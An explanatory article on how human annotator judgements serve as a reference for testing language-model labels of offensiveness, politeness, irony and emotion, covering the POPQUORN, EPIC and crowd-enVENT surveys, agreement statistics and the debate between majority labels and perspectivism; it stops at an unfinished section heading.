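# Human annotator judgements as a reference for testing language-model labels of offensiveness, politeness, emotion and irony

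## Four labelling tasks and the surveys that supply their human labels

Text annotation means labelling pieces of text, for example marking a comment as offensive or harmless, or a reply as ironic or sincere. Social scientists use these labels to measure things in collections too large for anyone to read, and engineers use them to train and test software. The people who assign the labels are called annotators, and many work through online platforms that pay by the task. Researchers have recently given much of this work to large language models, which are programs that are trained on huge amounts of text and follow written instructions (prompts). They usually judge a model's labels by comparing them with labels from people, which are called the human reference.

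Few would object to testing a model's labels against human labels on tasks where trained readers nearly always agree. Offensiveness, politeness, irony and emotion are harder cases, because competent readers disagree about them and their answers can change when the question is reworded. People can therefore dispute what a match with human labels proves, and the answer depends a good deal on how those labels were produced.

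### What annotators have to decide

In the offensiveness task, annotators rate Reddit comments from 1 to 5. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) reports that the comment "Women's studies is dumb though, stop defending your degree?" received a 5 from annotators under 30 and a 1 from most of those aged 50 and over.

The politeness task uses the same setup with emails, which the annotator imagines receiving from a colleague. An invented example is "Need the contract back by noon," which would be ordinary briskness in some offices and rude in others.

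For the irony task, annotators read a social media post and a reply to it, then decide whether the reply is ironic. In one pair, a user argues that American football games are rigged for money, and a second user replies "All valid points," which could be sincere or ironic.

The emotion task is to say which emotion a described event caused in the person it happened to. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, give the example "the dog ran towards me", which one reader may label joy and another fear.

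Researchers use models for labelling mostly to save money. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) paid their annotators $12 an hour, and the median person took 13 minutes to rate 50 comments, or about five cents a rating before the platform's fee. At that rate, rating a million comments once each would cost around $50,000, and one rating per comment is limited evidence. Mehrotra and colleagues call models promising tools for reducing the burden of annotation in social science, but they also warn that a model's labels can be mistaken, can reflect some people's standpoint better than others', and can reproduce stereotypes.

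To test a model's labels, a researcher has it label a few hundred or a few thousand texts that people have already labelled, then checks how far the two sets of labels differ. If the difference is small, the model labels the rest of the collection. If it is large, the researcher may drop the model, change the prompt, or use the human labels to correct the model's errors statistically, as Mehrotra and colleagues propose. They tested eight models this way, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

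### Four meanings of "a good label"

The usual way to test a model's label is to compare it with the labels people give. This requires deciding which people to ask and what to do when they disagree.

They may instead want to know whether the model would give the same label again. A language model typically picks each word at random from a set of likely candidates, so the same prompt and text can yield different labels on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less likely words. Li and colleagues collected 100 answers from each model for every combination of text and wording, at a temperature of 0.6, to see how much the labels varied. They also cite earlier work in which ChatGPT's output varied even at a temperature of zero.

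A model's label may also change when the instruction is reworded, for example when "rate" becomes "judge" or the list of labels runs from high to low instead of low to high. Ideally the label would stay the same, since the text has not changed. Researchers call sensitivity to such small changes prompt brittleness. It differs from run-to-run variation, because a model could answer consistently under each of two wordings but give different answers under the two. Pei and Jurgens put each of their rating questions to people in a single wording, as did the surveys of irony and of readers' emotion labels, so we cannot tell from these data how much the human answers would have changed under another wording.

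Finally, a label is valid if it captures the concept the researcher had in mind. Offensiveness might mean the reader's own reaction or what most people would object to. Pei and Jurgens asked annotators what they themselves thought. One wording that Li and colleagues tried defines offensiveness by how likely a text is to strike people as inappropriate, insulting or harmful "in a general social context". Someone who is hard to offend could honestly rate the same text 1 under the first definition and 4 under the second.

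Labels can match people's judgements without capturing the concept, even when those people agree with each other. *Dimensional Modeling of Emotions with Appraisal Theories* (Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger, 2023) describes a study by Paul Ekman in which Japanese and American observers judged emotions from pictures of faces. Agreement within the two groups was 0.79 and 0.86, but their accuracy in judging what the people in the pictures had actually felt was only 0.57 and 0.62, where guessing would give 0.50. A model trained to imitate those observers could have matched them closely and still been nearly useless for identifying those people's emotions.

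A cruder example is a program that labels every text in the irony data "not ironic". Its labels never change with repetition or rewording, and they match the majority of annotators on 2,118 of the 2,767 texts that have a clear majority (77%), even though the program cannot detect irony.

### POPQUORN, EPIC and crowd-enVENT

Three surveys supply most of the relevant human labels. All three recruited participants through Prolific, a platform for paid studies. The emotion row counts only the readers.

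| Task | Survey | Texts | Answer options | Annotators | Labels per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | POPQUORN | 1,500 Reddit comments | 1 to 5 | 262 | 8.7 on average |
| Politeness | POPQUORN | 3,718 emails | 1 to 5 | 506 | 6.7 on average |
| Irony | EPIC | 3,000 post–reply pairs | ironic, not ironic | 74 | 4.7 on average |
| Emotion | crowd-enVENT | 1,200 event descriptions | 12 emotions or none | about 1,200 | 5 |

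Pei and Jurgens created POPQUORN, which contains 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people across four tasks. Two of the tasks, answering reading-comprehension questions and rewriting emails, do not involve ratings. The other two, rating offensiveness and politeness, together have 38,078 ratings from 768 people. Pei and Jurgens wanted to find out whether an annotator's background affects the ratings, so they used a Prolific sample with the same distribution of sex, age and race as the United States population. They found that background does affect the ratings.

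Pei and Jurgens took the comments for the offensiveness task from Ruddit, an earlier set of 6,000 Reddit comments. Ruddit's annotators used best–worst scaling, picking the most and least offensive comments from small sets, and their picks gave each comment a score between −1 and 1. Pei and Jurgens dropped comments shorter than 4 words or longer than 100, quotations, and anything containing a link. From the remaining 5,658 they drew 1,500, favouring the middle of the range because they expected background to matter most in borderline cases. (The sampling shares they print are 10, 30, 50 and 20%, which add up to 110%, so one is presumably a mistake.) Favouring borderline comments suits their purpose, but it probably also produces more disagreement than an ordinary sample of Reddit comments would, and this carries over to any model test that uses the data.

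Each participant saw a content warning, gave consent and rated 50 comments. Participants were told "Consider you read the above comment on Reddit" and then asked "how offensive do you think it is?" The scale ran from 1 ("Not offensive at all") to 5 ("Very offensive"), and Pei and Jurgens do not name the points between. Li and colleagues later gave the task to models and to a new group of people. Before any deliberate changes in wording, their starting question already differed from the original, with five labels in words, no numbers and no mention of Reddit.

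To check annotator quality, Pei and Jurgens ran a pilot with eight people and scored them with MACE, a program that estimates each annotator's competence from the pattern of everyone's answers. They removed one person who scored below 0.1. MACE is somewhat ill-suited to this task because it relies on the assumption that every text has a true label which a competent annotator will tend to report, and Pei and Jurgens themselves warn against that assumption for subjective tasks. The averaged ratings from the full survey had a correlation of 0.67 with the old Ruddit scores, so the averages, at least, resemble what a different group of annotators had produced by a different method.

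The politeness texts are based on the Enron corpus, about 500,000 emails from senior managers of the failed energy company. Pei and Jurgens kept messages of 8 to 100 words and excluded automatic mail and messages with links. Most of the emails were fairly polite, so they used an existing politeness-scoring program to pick more of the curt ones. They then asked a separate set of participants to rewrite emails to sound more polite at work. The rating task mixes 1,372 originals with 2,346 rewrites, so Prolific participants rewrote nearly two thirds of the emails in the politeness data. Annotators each read 50 messages in random order. The instructions were "Consider you read this email from a colleague" and "how polite do you think it is?", on a scale from 1 ("not polite at all") to 5 ("Very polite"). Eight people again took part in a pilot. The rewrites averaged 3.6 and the originals 2.8, which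 suggests that raters and rewriters had roughly the same idea of politeness.

Later studies have used different subsets of POPQUORN. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) kept three randomly chosen ratings per text, to even out the numbers, and excluded ratings from people who had declined to give demographic information. Mehrotra and colleagues used 1,000 annotations from each of the two tasks. Papers that compare a model "with POPQUORN" may therefore be using noticeably different reference data.

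Frenda, Pedrani and colleagues (2023) built EPIC, the English Perspectivist Irony Corpus, to record how people from different places perceive irony, so they balanced the countries of both texts and annotators. They collected 300 post–reply pairs from Twitter and 300 from Reddit for each of Ireland, the United Kingdom, the United States, India and Australia. They used Twitter's location data to identify a tweet's country. On Reddit they had to assume the country from the forum, treating r/ireland as Irish and r/AskReddit as American, though the second assumption is questionable.

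They hired 76 native English speakers, 16 from the United Kingdom and 15 from each of the other four countries. All had a 99% completion rate on earlier Prolific tasks, and the numbers of men and women were nearly equal. Nobody living in India was available on the platform, so the Indian group consists of Indian nationals. Each person labelled 200 post-reply pairs drawn from all five countries. The pairs appeared in an interface that looked like a message chat, and annotators clicked one of two buttons to mark the reply as ironic or not, given the post, with no scale or "can't tell" option.

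Frenda and colleagues wanted to keep minority opinions, so they screened annotators with attention checks instead of removing those who disagreed with everyone else. Each new item had a 1% chance of being an instruction such as "please reply yes to this question", and anyone who got fewer than half of these right was excluded. Two people failed, which left 74. The filter is weak, because at 1% over 200 items the average annotator would see two checks and roughly one in eight would see none. Frenda and colleagues accept that some random noise may remain.

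*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), the report of a competition on learning from disagreement, uses a larger successor called MultiPICo. It contains 18,778 post–reply pairs in nine languages, labelled by 506 annotators who made the same yes-or-no decision about the reply.

Of the three, only Crowd-enVENT has an answer from the person who wrote the text. Troiano and colleagues built it in two phases in 2021. In the writing phase, participants received the name of an emotion and completed the sentence "I felt … when/because…" with a real event from their own lives. The options were twelve emotions (anger, boredom, disgust, fear, guilt, joy, pride, relief, sadness, shame, surprise and trust) and "no particular emotion". The writers also rated 21 statements about the event, such as whether it was sudden or whether they had caused it. These evaluations, which psychologists call appraisals,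 were the project's main interest. In this phase, 2,379 people wrote 6,600 texts, with 550 for each option except guilt and shame, which got 275 each because people have trouble telling them apart.

After three rounds, the texts had become repetitive. Writers often described losses and illnesses for sadness, and births and passed exams for joy. Troiano and colleagues then asked some writers for an experience that was special to them and gave others a list of topics to avoid. The lists appeared to work better, and the researchers kept them for the final rounds. Writers describing fear, for example, had to avoid plane journeys and being followed in the dark. The resulting texts are more varied than what people would first think to write, and their emotions are perhaps harder to identify.

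For the reading phase, Troiano and colleagues chose 1,200 of the texts, replaced emotion words with three dots, and gave each text to five readers. Each reader judged five texts, could take part only once, and could not have been one of the writers. Readers were asked to put themselves in the writer's shoes and choose the single emotion the event had caused, from the same thirteen options. They were asked for the writer's emotion because earlier research had found that annotators agree more when they infer the writer's feeling than when they report their own. Allowing only one emotion per text keeps the data comparable with older psychological studies but hides mixed feelings.

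Writers and readers had to speak English as a first language, be nationals of one of six English-speaking countries, and have an approval rate of at least 80% on previous work. They had to pass attention tests that involved ticking a specified box or typing a specified word, and they could not answer on a smartphone. The 5% of readers whose appraisal ratings came closest to the writer's own also received a £5 bonus. Readers could infer from this bonus that a right answer existed and that it was the writer's, an indication that neither POPQUORN nor EPIC gave its annotators.

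A model tested on crowd-enVENT can be compared with the five readers or with the writer. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (2025), one of the works that test a model on this corpus, describes the writers' and the readers' labels as two separate datasets. The writer's label is the closest thing in any of these surveys to an outside check on validity, but it can be wrong. The writer was given the emotion before choosing the event, the memory may be old, and Troiano and colleagues concede that some writers may have made up their events.

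### Turning answers into a reference

Because several people label each text, researchers have to convert their answers into a form they can compare with a model's label. The traditional method keeps only the majority label, the one that most annotators chose. The alternative is to keep the label distribution, the share of answers that each label received. If five people rate a comment 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5, the majority label is 1 and the distribution is 60% for 1 and 40% for 5. With numbered scales, some researchers use the average instead, here 2.6, a rating that nobody gave. The LeWiDi datasets include both majority labels and distributions, under the names "hard" and "soft" labels.

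Some texts also have no majority label. In EPIC, at least one annotator dissented on about two thirds of the texts. Frenda and colleagues count 649 texts with a majority for irony, 2,118 with a majority against, and 233 ties. *Perspectives in Play* (2025) gives 761 and 2,228 for the same corpus, leaving at most 11 ties. Presumably some rule assigned labels to the other ties, so about 7% of the reference labels depend on that rule rather than on the annotators' judgements of irony.

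Researchers get a model's label distribution by running the same prompt many times, so it records only how much the model's answers vary between runs. A human distribution can look the same, but it records the answers of different people, each answering once. EPIC's software never showed anyone the same pair twice, and crowd-enVENT's readers took part only once, so neither survey measured how much one person's answers would vary on a second try.

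To say how well two annotators agree, one could simply count the texts on which they gave the same label. The trouble is that some agreement comes free. If irony is rare, two people who hardly read the texts and mostly click "not ironic" will agree most of the time. Agreement coefficients subtract what chance would give. The best known, for two annotators, is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

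Here p_o is the observed share of texts on which the two agree, and p_e is the share expected if each assigned labels at random at their own usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose Ana and Ben label the same 20 replies, and each calls 5 of them ironic. They agree on 3 ironic replies and 13 non-ironic ones and disagree on the other 4, so their observed agreement, p_o, is 16/20, or 0.80. By chance, both would say "ironic" with probability 0.25 × 0.25 and both "not ironic" with probability 0.75 × 0.75, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.625. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or about 0.47, which means they achieved just under half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

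If irony is rarer, and Ana and Ben each call only 2 of the 20 replies ironic but never the same ones, they still agree on 16. But p_e is now 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.82, and kappa is −0.11. Troiano and colleagues warn that kappa may understate agreement when the labels are this lopsided, which is why papers often report plain accuracy beside it. It is arguable whether the negative value is unfair to Ana and Ben, since they never agreed on an ironic reply. But kappa is useful for detecting the program that always answers "not ironic". Its 77% match with EPIC's majority labels is exactly the agreement expected by chance, so its kappa is 0.

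Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance among more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used when texts have unequal numbers of labels, and on a 1-to-5 scale it can count a 1 and a 5 as a larger disagreement than a 4 and a 5. Pei and Jurgens report alphas of 0.29 for offensiveness and 0.43 for politeness.

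These coefficients describe how far annotators agree with one another across a whole set of texts. To compare two label distributions for a single text, say the answers under two wordings, or people against a model, researchers often use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Call the distributions P and Q, and let M be their average, label by label. Then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / mᵢ)

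where pᵢ, qᵢ and mᵢ are the shares of label i, the sums run over all labels, and a label with a share of zero adds nothing to its sum. The result is 0 when P and Q are identical. When they have no label in common it reaches its maximum, ln 2, or about 0.693.

Suppose ten people split 6, 2, 1, 1, 0 over five labels under one wording, and ten people split 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 under another. As shares, P is (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0) and Q is (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0), so their average, M, is (0.5, 0.25, 0.15, 0.1, 0). The sum for P is 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.2 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.667 = 0.0242. The fourth label adds nothing because its share is the same under both wordings. The same calculation for Q gives 0.0230. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of the two sums, so a shift of two answers out of ten gives a divergence of about 0.024.

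The formula does not account for the order of the labels. If those two answers had moved from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive" instead of to the adjacent, milder labels, the measure would have reflected only the changed shares, with no extra penalty for the distance. It also does not identify why two sets of answers differ. Two groups of ten people will seldom split in exactly the same way even when they read the same question, so small samples will usually show some divergence by chance.

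Many authors prefer the square root of the divergence, which behaves like an ordinary distance: going from P to Q by way of a third distribution is never shorter than going directly. For the ten people above, the square root is 0.15. A plain divergence of 0.15 would be more than six times as large as the one in the example, so readers of a table need to know which form it uses. Papers report either form, sometimes under the same name, and some use logarithms to base 2, which turn the 0.024 into 0.034 and raise the maximum to 1. Li and colleagues call their figures distance scores measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, and report 0.79 for Mixtral-8x7B on politeness when the labels were converted to a scale from 1 to 7. The plain natural-log form cannot exceed 0.693, so their scores must be square roots, or use base 2, or both.

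## The view that each text has one right label

The traditional approach treats human labels as measurements of a property that each text either has or lacks. On this view, when two annotators disagree, at least one has made a mistake. The majority label is then the best available estimate of the truth, and a model label that differs from it is probably wrong.

A good argument for this view is that researchers can define "offensive" for their purposes, even though the word is vague in ordinary use. For example, a definition might count insults aimed at a person but not swearing about the weather. Annotators who share the definition only have to check whether the text fits it, without relying on their own taste. Most of the remaining disagreement should come from slips, such as a wrong click or an overlooked "not", which voting is good at removing. If each annotator is right 80% of the time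 and their mistakes are independent, the majority of five is right 94% of the time, and the majority of eleven almost 99%.

The view that each text has one right label fits some tasks well. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) compared models' labels with human labels on whether statements from film reviews were positive or negative. The models matched the human label for between 92.25% (GPT-5.4-mini) and 95.25% (GLM-5.1) of the statements, and most of the mismatches were on statements that mixed praise with criticism. For example, the human annotator labelled "light, cute and forgettable" positive, while GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.1 both labelled it negative on the grounds that "forgettable" outweighed the mild compliments. It is hard to say which label was wrong, or whether either was, but such cases were a small part of the data.

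### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

Whether annotators agree depends heavily on what the researcher asks them to do. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish prescriptive instructions, which tell annotators to apply one written standard regardless of their own views, from descriptive instructions, which ask for those views. They consider neither kind better in general. An engineer enforcing a platform's content policy needs labels that follow the policy, while a social scientist studying what people find hateful needs people's own opinions. They criticise datasets whose creators never chose between the two, because the labels then record neither a single standard nor an interpretable range of opinion.

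Under prescriptive instructions, disagreement shows that an annotator misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap, and the researcher can fix either problem. Under descriptive instructions, two annotators can give opposite answers and both be right, so an agreement coefficient measures, at best, how subjective the task is. Low agreement is then not evidence that the annotators did poor work.

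To illustrate the contrast, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had them all label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered the descriptive question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another used detailed guidelines to answer "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" A control group answered the second question with only a short definition of hate speech.

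| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal feeling | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |
| Criteria, with a short definition | 72.50% | 0.15 |

The kappa of 0.20 implies that chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement, only a little below the observed 74%. The detailed guidelines made a very large difference to agreement, but the short definition made none. The posts that divided the control group did not differ systematically from those that divided the descriptive group. Röttger and colleagues infer that people who receive little guidance tend to rely on their own views, even when they are asked about criteria. For the majority-label view, this means that a definition of a sentence or two may not be enough to make annotators apply the same concept.

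The experiment shows that researchers can get annotators to agree, but not that the label they agree on is right. If the guidelines had said to call a post hateful whenever it contained a word from a certain list, the 20 annotators would probably have agreed even more closely, and the labels would have been a poor guide to hatefulness. A prescriptive label is correct relative to a standard that somebody chose. Röttger and colleagues accept this and see an advantage in writing the standard down, because people can then read it and object to it.

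Written standards also leave some cases unsettled. Facebook's moderators were working from 300 pages of guidelines in 2021, and according to Röttger and colleagues, even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave some room for interpretation. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) makes a similar point about criminal law, where experts may differ in their judgement. It still recommends prescriptive instructions for most hate-speech datasets, because they are used to train programs that give each message a single label, and such programs need consistent examples. It also notes that nearly everyone agrees on some clear cases, even if people disagree on borderline ones.

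*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a thorough version of the prescriptive approach. Experienced scholars and journalists apply written editorial standards to language models' responses, and a senior expert settles the cases on which they disagree. Their disagreements are also used to revise the protocol, since a standard that keeps dividing people may be badly written. In cases of what the paper calls "reasonable pluralism", competent experts disagree at a deep level and redrafting the standard would not help, so a larger group of experts votes. The vote produces a usable label, but it gives no reason to think that the outvoted experts misread the text.

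POPQUORN's questions about offensiveness and politeness are clearly descriptive, so the kappa of 0.78 does not support the majority-label view for these data. The readers in crowd-enVENT inferred the writer's emotion, which is neither applying a rule nor reporting one's own reaction.

### Agreement on the four tasks

Measured agreement on these tasks, such as POPQUORN's alphas of 0.29 and 0.43, is mostly closer to the descriptive group's than to that of the group with detailed guidelines. In *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) had three people label each tweet for sarcasm, which is closely related to irony, and found pairwise kappas between 0.36 and 0.39, even though they had recruited annotators of the same gender and country to reduce differences in how people understand sarcasm.

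Other studies have found both lower and higher values. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which collects published agreement figures, lists an alpha of 0.18 for ratings of hate speech and offensiveness. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports 0.68 for the toxicity of sentences and 0.86 for how positive or negative they are, both on a seven-point scale.

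| What people judged | Source | Agreement | Labels per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech and offensiveness | Listed in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* | α = 0.18 | up to 56 |
| Offensiveness | Pei and Jurgens | α = 0.29 | 8.7 on average |
| Toxicity | *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* | α = 0.68 | 15 |
| Politeness | Pei and Jurgens | α = 0.43 | 6.7 on average |
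| Sarcasm | Oprea and Magdy | κ = 0.36 to 0.39 | 3 |
| Sentiment | *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* | α = 0.86 | 10 |

Toxicity and offensiveness are similar concepts, so the gap between 0.68 and 0.29 may come partly from the choice of texts. Pei and Jurgens deliberately favoured borderline comments, whereas a collection with plenty of obvious insults and obvious pleasantries will produce high agreement even with minimal instructions. An agreement coefficient depends on the task, the annotators and the texts, so it is risky to quote one as if it described "offensiveness" in general.

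There are fewer agreement coefficients to report for emotion. Troiano and colleagues describe agreement in emotion annotation as comparatively low across the field. This is partly why they collected information about their annotators' personalities and backgrounds.

Low agreement does not by itself refute the view that each text has one right label. In the irony corpus EPIC, at least one annotator dissented on about two thirds of the texts. If every text had one right label and each of five annotators independently got it wrong 20% of the time, at least one would dissent on 67% of the texts, and the majority would still be right on 94%. However, an error rate of 20% seems high for native speakers answering a yes-or-no question, and there is evidence that disagreement is reproducible, which it would not be if it came only from random mistakes.

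Researchers sometimes test models only on the texts where annotators agreed. The two annotators for *NEPSEE* (2026), a set of Nepali sentences labelled for sentiment, rarely disagreed about whether a sentence was positive or negative, but they often disagreed about how strong the sentiment was and whether a sentence was neutral. *NEPSEE* leaves out the 1,704 sentences that one annotator labelled differently from the other as positive, neutral or negative, and acknowledges that models score higher on the remaining sentences than they would on the full set. Removing these sentences is a reasonable way to get dependable labels, but it cannot provide evidence that every text has one right label, because it discards the texts that might not have one.

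Discarding texts on which annotators disagree can remove much of the data. In *Evaluating Cultural Reasoning and Robustness in LLMs for Spanish Political Discourse* (2026), all three annotators agreed on the sentiment of 849 out of 1,354 political posts, or 62.7%. They agreed on 69% of the posts from Facebook but only 48% of those from YouTube. Testing a model only on the unanimous posts would exclude more than half of the YouTube posts, and the excluded posts are the ones for which a researcher would most like to know whether the model is reliable.

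### What a majority of five can establish

Suppose 60% of people would call a comment inoffensive and 40% would call it offensive. A model that perfectly predicts the majority label will answer "inoffensive", which will match the answer of a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. No model can do better without knowing which person it will be compared with, so an accuracy of 60% could mean that the model is mediocre or that it predicts the majority perfectly.

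Two randomly chosen people agree less often than that. They both say "inoffensive" with probability 0.6 × 0.6 and both say "offensive" with probability 0.4 × 0.4, so they agree 52% of the time. A model can therefore agree with people more often than people agree with each other, so agreement between people is not really an upper limit on a model's performance, although researchers often use it as one. In *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026), a study of how well models recognise changes between policy documents, two coders reached a kappa of 0.527 with each other and a trained classifier reached 0.524. The paper describes this as 99% of the human ceiling and concludes that the remaining errors are at the level of the ambiguity in the labels. The labels are ambiguous, since the best models scored about 2.4 times as high on the pairs where the coders agreed. But if some of the disputed pairs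 are like the 60–40 comment, the classifier could still have room to improve.

In practice researchers compare models with the majority label of a small panel, which brings in a second problem. A panel of five gives the wrong majority for our comment if two or fewer of its members say "inoffensive":

P = 0.4⁵ + 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴ + 10 × 0.6² × 0.4³ = 0.010 + 0.077 + 0.230 ≈ 0.32

About 32% of the time, then, the majority label of five people is the opposite of what most of the population would say. The perfect model would be marked wrong in those cases and would score 68%. Two separate panels of five would give the same majority label only 57% of the time, so repeating the survey would change many of the labels even if the texts and the public stayed the same.

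A reversal is much less likely when more people agree about a text. If 80% of people would call the comment inoffensive, a panel of five reverses the majority about 6% of the time, and at 90% less than 1% of the time. Larger panels also reduce the risk, but slowly. For the 60–40 comment, the risk is still 25% with 11 annotators and 15% with 25, and falls to 2% only with about 100. Anyone using the majority labels of EPIC or crowd-enVENT, which have about five labels per text, would benefit from checking how many were decided by a single vote.

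When 60% of annotators label a comment inoffensive and 40% label it offensive, a defender of the majority label can fairly attribute the split to sampling error and propose hiring more annotators. More annotators do give a better estimate of what most of the population would say. Whether the majority label is true of the comment depends on why the 40% answered differently. If they made a mistake, the majority is right. If they read the comment carefully and were offended, more annotators would only measure the size of the majority more precisely. The vote counts are the same in both cases, so they cannot show which one applies.

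*Jawboning the Fed* (2026), which used both people and models to classify articles about political pressure on the US central bank, treats the majority label of its three human raters as the best available proxy for the true classification rather than as ground truth. Each pair of raters agreed on 67% to 68% of the articles, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.50. Ten of the 250 articles had no majority label and were left out of the main comparison. The paper points out that requiring at least two raters to agree selects the easier articles and inflates the models' accuracy.

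*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that when the annotator's reliability is unknown, one human label per text is generally not enough to determine a model's accuracy without further assumptions. It suggests collecting repeated labels or having an expert decide the label. Another option for some tasks is to ask the person who wrote the text.

### Asking the author

Writers can say what emotion they felt or whether they meant something ironically. If a writer felt relief, readers who answer "joy" are wrong about the writer's emotion, even if they all agree. *Experiencer-Specific Emotion and Appraisal Prediction* (2022) observes that most research on emotion in text tries either to recover the emotion the writer expressed or to predict the emotion the text evokes in readers. The writer can settle only what they themselves felt, not what the text evokes in readers.

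Offensiveness and politeness depend on how people receive the text. A manager who emails "Need the contract back by noon" may not mean to be rude, but the email can still be rude. If the manager sincerely says the email was meant to be friendly, that affects whether we should blame the manager, but it does not make a colleague who felt snubbed wrong about the email.

Troiano and colleagues conclude from crowd-enVENT that readers can reliably recover the writer's emotion, and that trained text classifiers perform about as well as the readers. They give two nearly identical sentences as an example. "The tyrant passed away" suggests relief and "my dog passed away" suggests sadness, because readers infer the emotion from what they know about tyrants, dogs and people.

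The same reliance on typical reactions misleads readers when the writer's reaction was unusual, or when several reactions would be typical. Writers described births and passed exams for joy, pride and relief alike, so a reader who sees "I felt … when I passed the exam" cannot tell which of the three the writer meant, and may be marked wrong despite understanding the sentence. Many of the texts written for "no particular emotion" describe dramatic events that happened to leave the writer unmoved. Careful readers will tend to label these texts wrongly, and taking a majority vote will make these errors more consistent. Comparing readers with writers shows how often a label differs from the writer's emotion, but it does not distinguish careless reading from a text with too little information.

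*Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) provides a similar comparison for speech, using recorded clips that were each meant to express a particular emotion and were judged by five listeners. Individual judgements matched the intended emotion 66.4% of the time. Taking the most common of the five answers as the label raised the match rate to 79.1%, so combining answers removed a good deal of error, much as the majority-label view predicts. However, it would have removed more if the errors had been independent. With an equal 66.4% chance of a correct answer on every clip, outright majorities alone would have reached about 79%, and clips on which the right answer led with only two votes would have added more. Listeners must therefore have tended to fail on the same clips. Their most common answer was right for 92% of the neutral clips but only 67% of those expressing fear, and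 they repeatedly mistook certain emotions for certain others.

A model that always identified the intended emotion would therefore score 79.1% against the listeners' labels. A researcher who treated those labels as correct would conclude that the model had mislabelled about one clip in five.

Oprea and Magdy applied the same kind of check to sarcasm. They asked Twitter users to each supply one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets they had posted. The users also had to explain why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rephrase it sincerely, which made it harder to relabel an old tweet on a whim. A linguist then removed tweets with unclear explanations, leaving 777 sarcastic and 3,707 non-sarcastic ones. Three other people labelled each tweet in the test portion, and the majority label became the perceived label.

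| | Readers' majority: sarcastic | Readers' majority: not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Author: sarcastic | 61 | 26 |
| Author: not sarcastic | 50 | 322 |

(These counts add up to 459 tweets, although a fifth of the dataset, the stated size of the test portion, would be about 897.)

The readers' majority identified 61 of the 87 tweets meant sarcastically, or 70%. Of the 111 tweets it labelled sarcastic, 50 were sincere, or 45%. Overall it matched the author on 83% of the tweets, hardly better than the 81% from answering "not sarcastic" every time. Kappa is a fairer measure of the readers' performance because it corrects for chance agreement. Calculated from these counts, kappa between the readers' majority and the authors is about 0.51, higher than the 0.36 to 0.39 between individual readers. This is again what one would expect if the sarcasm is real and voting removes some of the noise in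 readers' judgements.

Oprea and Magdy conclude from the same results that third-party labels should not be trusted for sarcasm. That warning is fair when the goal is to recover what the author intended, but too strong for other purposes. They say that the author's intention matters for tasks such as opinion mining, while the interpretations of different audiences matter for tasks such as hate speech detection. A reader who takes a sincere tweet as sarcastic is wrong about the author's intention, but the label still records how the tweet came across to that reader. The readers also saw the tweets in isolation, and many of the tweets may have been clearer to followers who knew the author or had read the conversation.

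A model's score can depend heavily on which labels are used as the reference. In 2019, Oprea and Magdy tested sarcasm-detection programs that were far weaker than current language models. They reported F-scores, which combine the share of sarcastic tweets a program finds with the share of its "sarcastic" labels that are correct. One program scored 0.874 on tweets that counted as sarcastic because of their hashtags, but only 0.364 on tweets labelled by their authors, where human readers scored 0.616. *SarcasmBench* (2024) tests language models on six datasets, including a successor to iSarcasm with authors' labels and others that rely on hashtags or annotators. Good results on one kind of label may not carry over to another.

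EPIC's majority labels are evidence of which replies readers find ironic, but they don't establish what the writers meant. In principle, researchers could check this by asking the writers, as iSarcasm did.

POPQUORN's labels can't be checked this way even in principle, because nobody's word settles how offensive a comment is or how polite an email is. A researcher can still give these texts one right label by writing a rule and appointing someone to apply it, or by stipulating that "offensive" means whatever most members of a named population find offensive. In either case the label is right because of that decision, and testing a model against it measures whether the model follows the rule or predicts what most of that population finds offensive.

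## The view that the whole spread of human labels is the reference

Many researchers think that the minority's answers belong in the reference too. For them, if 60% of people label a comment "inoffensive" and 40% "offensive", the correct answer is that 60–40 split, and a model does well if its label distribution matches it. A model that gives "inoffensive" 60% and one that gives it 99% score the same against the majority label, but only the first model's output would show a forum's moderators that the comment will upset many readers.

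Researchers often call this position perspectivism. It suits POPQUORN's ratings particularly well, because they record personal opinions.

### Disagreement as information

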